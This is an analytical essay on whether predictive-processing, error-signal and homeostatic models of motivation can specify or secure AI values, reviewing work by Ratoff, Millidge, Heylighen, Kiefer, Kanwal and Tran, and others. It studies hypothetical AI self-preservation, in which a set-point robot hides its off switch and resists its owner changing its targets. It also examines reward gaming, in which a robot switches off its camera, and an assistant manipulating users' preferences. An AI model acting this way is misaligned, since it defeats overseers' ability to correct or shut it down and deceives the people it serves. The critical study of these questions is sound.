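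A signal that reliably accompanies satisfaction is not enough to specify an AI's values. Suppose heroin raised such a signal more than anything else in a person's life. An AI designed to raise the signal would then supply heroin or stimulate the brain directly. As a commenter on Worley's post pointed out, people want things to happen in the world, not a certain brain state. The signal is useful only as evidence of what those things are.

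The AI would therefore have to learn what each signal is about. Suppose a mother feels relief every night when her son texts to say he is home. Her relief could be about his safety, the text, or the buzz of the phone, since the three have always occurred together. An AI that sent convincing fake texts would produce the same relief even if he were in hospital. The commenter compared the task to translation as the philosophers W. V. Quine and Paul Grice understood it. Quine argued that a linguist who hears a stranger use a word whenever a rabbit runs past can't be certain that it means "rabbit".

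Designers could tell the AI to trust the signal only in normal circumstances, and to treat heroin as abnormal. But antidepressants, coffee and painkillers also act on the brain, and most people would not want an AI to dismiss their benefits. To tell these cases apart, the AI would need to know which influences people endorse, and would have to learn much of that from what they say and do. It would then need the same normative assumptions as an AI that learned from behaviour alone.

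People's views about ethics are even harder to find in an error signal. People have opinions about what they ought to want, how to make decisions fairly, whether a perfect copy of them would still be them, and how many people there should be. An AI that learns from behaviour can learn these the same way it learns opinions about food, since people talk about both. An AI that learns from error signals may find a set point for hunger, but it is hard to imagine one for how many people there should be.

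Worley replied that the brain must compute these opinions too, so a complete account of what it computes would include them. That seems right, but the account would also include the person's mistakes, prejudices and bad habits, and somebody would still have to say which parts were her values. Another commenter asked how anyone would transfer the values of an error-minimising brain to an AI that plans far better than people do. Worley said he had no specific scheme yet. The first commenter still ended up with a more favourable view of the general idea, as long as the AI treats brain states as indirect evidence.

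### People who predict what they dread

Jan Kulveit, who later compared language models with active inference agents, described a case in which low prediction error is a bad guide to what someone wants. A person whose model of the world strongly predicts failure and suffering may act in ways that cause both, which keeps his prediction error low.

Suppose a student is sure he will fail his exam, so he doesn't study, and he fails. His prediction was accurate, so an AI that took low prediction error as a sign of approval would conclude that things had gone well for him, and might help him fail the next exam. Kulveit suspected that people are biased towards proving their models right, even when this harms them. A more ordinary explanation of the student's behaviour is that he wanted to pass but thought studying was pointless. Under either explanation, he predicted failure but did not want it.

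A commenter suggested a third explanation for such behaviour, which is that people like to be seen to be right. To rule this out, an experimenter could test an animal that doesn't live in groups. The animal would learn to push an object to a target while receiving false information about where the object was. The experimenter would then suddenly correct the information. An animal that wanted to make its predictions true might first push the object back to where it had believed it to be. But the commenter admitted that the animal might also do this because it knew the route from there better.

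Kulveit's case is part of a broader model of the mind as a collection of subsystems. Each one tracks something, such as hunger or social status, "predicts" a desirable level of it (a set point, in the terms used here), and sends an error signal when the actual level differs. He was 95 per cent confident in predictive processing as an account of perception and 60 per cent confident in active inference as a basic design of the mind, but only 10 per cent confident that Friston's account of motivation was complete. He added the subsystems to explain the motivation he thought it left out.

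If he is right, a list of set points would not show what a person will do or agree to, because that depends on how her subsystems settle their disagreements. An AI could also influence the result through its questions. For example, a man might agree to a strict diet after a large lunch but refuse it when hungry before dinner, so an AI that wanted his agreement could choose when to ask. Kulveit also worried that if an AI worked out what a person would want with more time and intelligence, some subsystems might gain more than others, and one could take over.

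The commenter was more optimistic, arguing that if each subsystem has clear preferences, an AI only needs a fair way to divide things between them. This would work well for someone torn between seeing friends and getting enough sleep. But a recovering alcoholic may not think his craving deserves a fair share, and the AI would need to know whether to side with him against it.

### An AI that minimises prediction error

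The philosopher William Ratoff proposed a way to avoid listing values at all. Ratoff (2021), in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?*, argues as follows:

1. Any future AI with general intelligence will have a predictive processing architecture. People may choose to build it that way, it may be the easiest way, or it may be the only way that works.
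2. An AI with this architecture will come to share people's moral motivations, such as valuing humanity as an end and avoiding harm, whatever it was motivated to do at first.
3. Such an AI will therefore pose little threat to humanity.

Even if researchers found a good way to align AI, some developers might not bother to use it. Most proposals leave this problem unsolved. Ratoff's argument, if it worked, would solve it, because those developers' AI would become moral anyway.

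In a 2022 reply, Beren Millidge, a critic of expected free energy, reconstructed the reasoning behind the second premise as follows. An agent that minimises prediction error in everything it does will act as its data lead it to expect. Most human behaviour has been more or less moral, and nobody has taken over the world, so an agent that learned from human behaviour wouldn't try to.

Millidge accepted that such an agent would probably be safe, but thought it would be useless, because people want superintelligent AI to do things they can't already do. Suppose an AI doctor has learned from the records of 1,000 doctors. For a certain illness, 900 of them prescribed the usual drug and one prescribed a much better one. Prescribing the usual drug has a surprise of 0.11 nats, and the better one has a surprise of 6.91, so the AI will prescribe the usual drug even if it has worked out that the other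 would save more patients. For the same reason, it won't seize control of the hospital.

Developers could instead define the error as the distance between the current state of the world and a desired one. The AI would then be useful, but the architecture would no longer make it safe, because developers could choose any desired state and so encode the same goals as they could with utilities. Ratoff's argument therefore seems to need two different kinds of AI, since his first premise is plausible only for an AI that pursues goals, while his second is plausible for one that imitates people.

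Calling imitators "useless" now looks too strong. Language models started as imitators, and an imitator that can produce a competent specialist's answer at any hour is very useful. But developers then added preferences, which raised the problem of choosing the right ones.

Imitation also passes on whatever morals the data contain. An AI that learned from the conduct of colonial merchants in 1738 would have kept slaves, and Benjamin Lay's campaign against slavery would have given it a large prediction error.

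Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, is more confident about today's data. He argues that most authors write what their readers will find acceptable, so a language model learns ethical values along with facts. If someone asks it to complete "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly condemn killing. In his view, a model designing a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

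This probably holds for outrageous cases that many people have written about. It is less certain to hold in new situations, or when an AI's own role is part of what it predicts. The model that Tice and colleagues trained on ordinary text often chose the bad option for an AI, even though such text is full of disapproval of lying and theft.

### Several set points instead of a maximum

An agent that maximises something never has enough of it. Heylighen compares this danger to the legend of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could neither eat nor hug his family. Roland Pihlakas and others propose instead giving AI homeostatic goals with several set points. The agent would count too much of something as an error, just like too little.

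Suppose a household robot has seven hours a day for three jobs. Its owner would like four hours of cleaning, three of cooking, and three of keeping her father company. One version maximises points, earning three for each hour of cleaning, two for cooking and one for company. A second version minimises the distance from the owner's targets, and a third minimises the squared distance.

| Hours of cleaning, cooking and company | Points | Total distance from targets | Total squared distance |
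|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 0, 0 | 21 | 9 | 27 |
| 4, 3, 0 | 18 | 3 | 9 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 15 | 3 | 3 |

The maximiser cleans for seven hours and lets everybody go hungry. A robot that minimises plain distance from its targets doesn't clean too much, but it is indifferent between sharing out the missing three hours and leaving the father alone all day. With squared distance, one large shortfall is worse than three small ones, so the robot shares them out. Given ten hours, it would meet all three targets and have no reason to use an eleventh. This robot seems much safer than the maximiser in both satiation and balance.

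However, a robot that has reached its targets can still try to make sure it stays there. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will switch it off tomorrow. It would then miss all three targets, for a squared distance of 16 + 9 + 9 = 34, so its expected error is 0.34. If it hides the switch, its expected error falls to zero. The benefit is small, but once the house is clean, no other action would reduce the error more. A more intelligent robot could find more things to guard against, and its precautions could become extreme even though its targets are modest.

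Kiefer suggests that a "paperclip stabilizer" may be less threatening than a paperclip maximiser. He also notes that an agent with homeostatic goals could come to avoid its own destruction, because it would be far from its targets shortly before it was destroyed. That tendency is useful in an animal but not in a machine that people may need to turn off.

A designer could tell the robot to ignore any expected error below 0.5. It would then leave the switch alone at a 1 per cent risk but hide it at 2 per cent, where the expected error would be 0.68. The designer could also make interference with people an error, which should help if she can define interference. Neither measure stops the robot from reaching its targets by deceiving itself. Kiefer mentions the standard example of a cleaning robot that turns off its camera because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. A robot with a set point of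 zero for visible mess could do the same.

A model may also fail to follow such goals, as the chatbots that Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested sometimes did. But the robot that hides its switch is following its goal very well.

### Who chooses the set points

The owner chose three hours of company for her father, but he might have wanted one hour, or a different robot. Even when only one person's wishes count, they are hard to write down. Heylighen points out that someone buying an ordinary product may care about its price, safety, beauty, reliability and effect on the environment, among other things. Beauty has no agreed unit, and few people could say whether safety matters to them three times as much as beauty or one and a half times. People also notice many of their values only when something goes wrong, as Midas did.

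What people want can also depend on how the options are described. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the outcomes are the same. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. All four change over time, partly through the choices people make and the tools they use. A set point copied from a person at 20 may therefore suit them badly at 50.

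This is a reason to let set points change, but it is unclear who should change them. If the robot could lower its own targets and judge the result by the new ones, it could remove every error by setting its targets to no cleaning, no cooking and no company. If it judges a change by its present targets, it won't do that, but it will also resist correction. Suppose the owner wants to raise the target for company from three hours to five. Under the present target, five hours would be an error of 2² = 4 every day, so the robot has a reason to stop her. Kiefer makes the general point that a simulated agent's present reward function governs any decision to change that function.

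Designers could let only people change a robot's targets and try to make the robot indifferent to those changes, but it could still influence the people who make them. An assistant whose goal is a satisfied user can gradually make her easier to please instead of learning what she likes. Kanwal and Tran see a mild version of this in YouTube recommendations that turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan in one weekend.

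Kanwal and Tran want designers to control how AI affects the way people's preferences develop, rather than aim at fixed preferences. Changes should leave people with coherent preferences that they endorse on reflection and base on good evidence, and people should be free from manipulation and have room to choose when the future is uncertain. This describes the problem better than a fixed list of set points does. But these conditions are values too, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts. A persuasive AI might also change what people endorse on reflection, which would make endorsement a weak safeguard if nobody could measure the AI's influence separately.

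### Motivation that starts in the hardware

Kiefer thinks that giving an AI better goals would not be enough. He argues that if an AI has no values of its own, nobody can trust it to keep behaving well in new circumstances. He uses "deep alignment" to mean that the AI is motivated in the way living things are, so that it values something in the first place.

In his account, a tendency towards entropy drives living things. Entropy measures how widely a system's possible states are spread. Bodies, genes and knowledge limit this tendency and give it direction, as the arrangement of logs shapes a fire. Hunger and fear are such limits. An animal would soon die without them, but they aren't the source of its activity.

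One formal model that he cites is empowerment, which favours situations in which an agent's actions make a large difference:

empowerment = uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty about the outcome once the action is known

Suppose an agent picks one of four doors at random. If each door leads to a different room, the uncertainty about which room it will enter is ln 4 = 1.39 nats before anyone knows which door it picked and zero afterwards, so its empowerment is 1.39 nats. If all the doors lead to the same room, both uncertainties are zero, and so is its empowerment. If a machine sends the agent to one of the four rooms at random whichever door it picks, both uncertainties are 1.39 nats and its empowerment is again zero. The agent therefore seeks variety it can control rather than mere noise.

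Programming such a formula into an ordinary computer would not be enough for Kiefer, who thinks that ordinary computers suppress the fluctuations behind real motivation. Researchers have begun to build small thermodynamic computers that use physical noise in their calculations. Kiefer considers these a possible first step, but advises great caution about creating complex artificial life.

He sees an advantage in organisms' ability to change their own goals. People alter their set points by changing their habits, and even innate fears can change permanently under the right conditions. In his view, this makes them less likely to pursue one reward obsessively. It also makes them less predictable. If an AI could revise its deepest goals, people could not rely on earlier checks of its values.

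His account also barely constrains what the AI would value. He accepts that, on this account, plankton are deeply aligned with human beings. He adds that agreeing on particular goals requires at least a similar scale of agency, and that agreeing on matters such as politics requires a similar culture and history. So even if he is right about motivation, engineers who built an AI on his principles would still have to give it the values they wanted. An agent that looks for situations it can control might also object to people limiting its options.

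He answers that an AI would have a kind of wisdom if it understood its actions and felt no deep compulsion to take one course over another. He finds similar ideals in Aristotle, Kant and Zen Buddhism. But a person can be free of compulsions without caring about anyone. A lifeguard with no strong attachment to any outcome might stay calm, but most swimmers would prefer one who strongly wanted to save them.

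### A worm that climbs towards food

Sennesh and Ramstead start from taxis, a much simpler kind of motivation in which an organism moves towards or away from something, as when a bacterium swims towards food. They propose that feelings evolved from taxis.

Their model animal is *C. elegans*, a tiny worm whose nervous system researchers have mapped completely. Some of its sensory neurons appear to signal relative changes in the concentration of a smell or chemical:

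signal = change in ln (concentration) ÷ time

If the concentration rises from 10 to 11 in a second, the signal is 0.095, and it is also 0.095 if the concentration rises from 100 to 110. For a moving worm, this can also be written as

signal = steepness × speed × cosine of the angle between the worm's direction and the steepest way up

Suppose the logarithm of the concentration rises by 0.5 per millimetre and the worm crawls at 0.2 millimetres per second. The signal is 0.1 if the worm heads straight up the slope, 0.05 if it heads 60 degrees away from that direction, zero if it crawls across the slope, and −0.1 if it heads straight down. The worm finds the food without a map by turning until the signal is as large as possible.

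Other neurons monitor the worm's body and determine how much each attraction counts, so a need for food can make the slope towards food steeper. Sennesh and Ramstead suggest that evolution then applied this kind of navigation to the body itself, so that an animal steers through internal conditions such as temperature and energy, and valence signals whether it is heading uphill. They think systems for learning about future reward came later and speed up or slow down the movement.

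As in Van de Cruys's theory, valence depends on a rate of change, but the worm needs no prediction error. Its signal depends on how the present concentration differs from the one a moment ago, not from a forecast. If the hypothesis is right, the most basic form of good and bad existed before the predictions that the theory uses to explain it.

They chose the worm *C. elegans* because learned forecasts make the landscape hard to see in mice and people. Someone who walks past a bakery to reach the dentist, for example, is responding to benefits she expects much later. The worm can associate cues from different senses, but they write that it doesn't associate them over time, so its movements depend on what it senses now.

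They hope that knowing how feelings work would help an AI interpret behaviour. It could learn a person's landscape from her actions, with biology ruling out many of the absurd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann worried about. This might help, but the AI would still need assumptions. A worm that crawls away from food may be turning at random, or following a smell that the observer hasn't noticed. To learn the landscape from its path, the observer has to assume how often worms go the wrong way, and people go the wrong way for many more reasons than worms do.

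Heroin is also still a problem because it could count as a very steep climb through the body's inner landscape. Sennesh and Ramstead suggest that such landscapes could capture lasting preferences, such as the desire to keep a promise, but they don't model one. They acknowledge that direct evidence from vertebrates is limited, and that a model for humans would need learning over time, an understanding of other minds, and far more dimensions than warmth and food. They describe how to simulate the worm but report no results.

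They conclude that an aligned AI must represent people's feelings and beliefs. That seems likely for an AI that helps people in everyday life. But representing them isn't enough to make an AI aligned, because a good con artist also represents his victims' feelings and beliefs.

### Whether an AI should have drives

Heylighen also traces values to the body, but he doesn't want to copy them into machines. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves, and natural selection removed those that did it badly. The survivors have what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, which reject harmful actions before they can kill the animal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Evolution kept adding selectors, from cell membranes to pain to social norms. The selectors often conflict, and no part of the organism combines them into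 a single score.

Heylighen thinks a language model's preferences are all acquired and that it has no inherent values, because it doesn't have to maintain itself. Kiefer sees this lack of living motivation as a reason for distrust, but Heylighen finds it reassuring. Animals fight for dominance because their ancestors competed for food and mates, whereas developers and users select AI for being useful. He thinks flattery is a more realistic danger than a desire for power.

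Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found emotion-related representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence the model's behaviour. This suggests that a system without a body to protect can acquire something that works like an emotion by learning from people. It doesn't show that the model feels anything or has a drive to survive.

An AI with no drive for power could also seek it to help with a task. The household robot hid its switch only to keep the house clean. Heylighen replies that no agent could work out all the steps such a strategy requires. If an answer has 500 words and each could be any of 10,000, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers, far too many to compare. An intelligent system therefore has to ignore nearly everything, and it uses values to judge what is relevant. Language models get their values from human writing, so he concludes that their intelligence and values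 can't be separated.

He is right that an agent needs some method for deciding what to ignore, but that method need not be ethical. A chess program ignores most possible moves without using any ethical criteria. Seizing power doesn't require a complete list of obstacles, and many Roman usurpers succeeded without one.

Heylighen does warn against AI agents that could copy themselves with variations. Those that spread fastest would become the most common, whether or not they were useful to anyone. Agents that needed electricity to multiply might begin to compete with people for it. Natural selection would then give these agents values of their own that nobody had chosen, as it did with animals.
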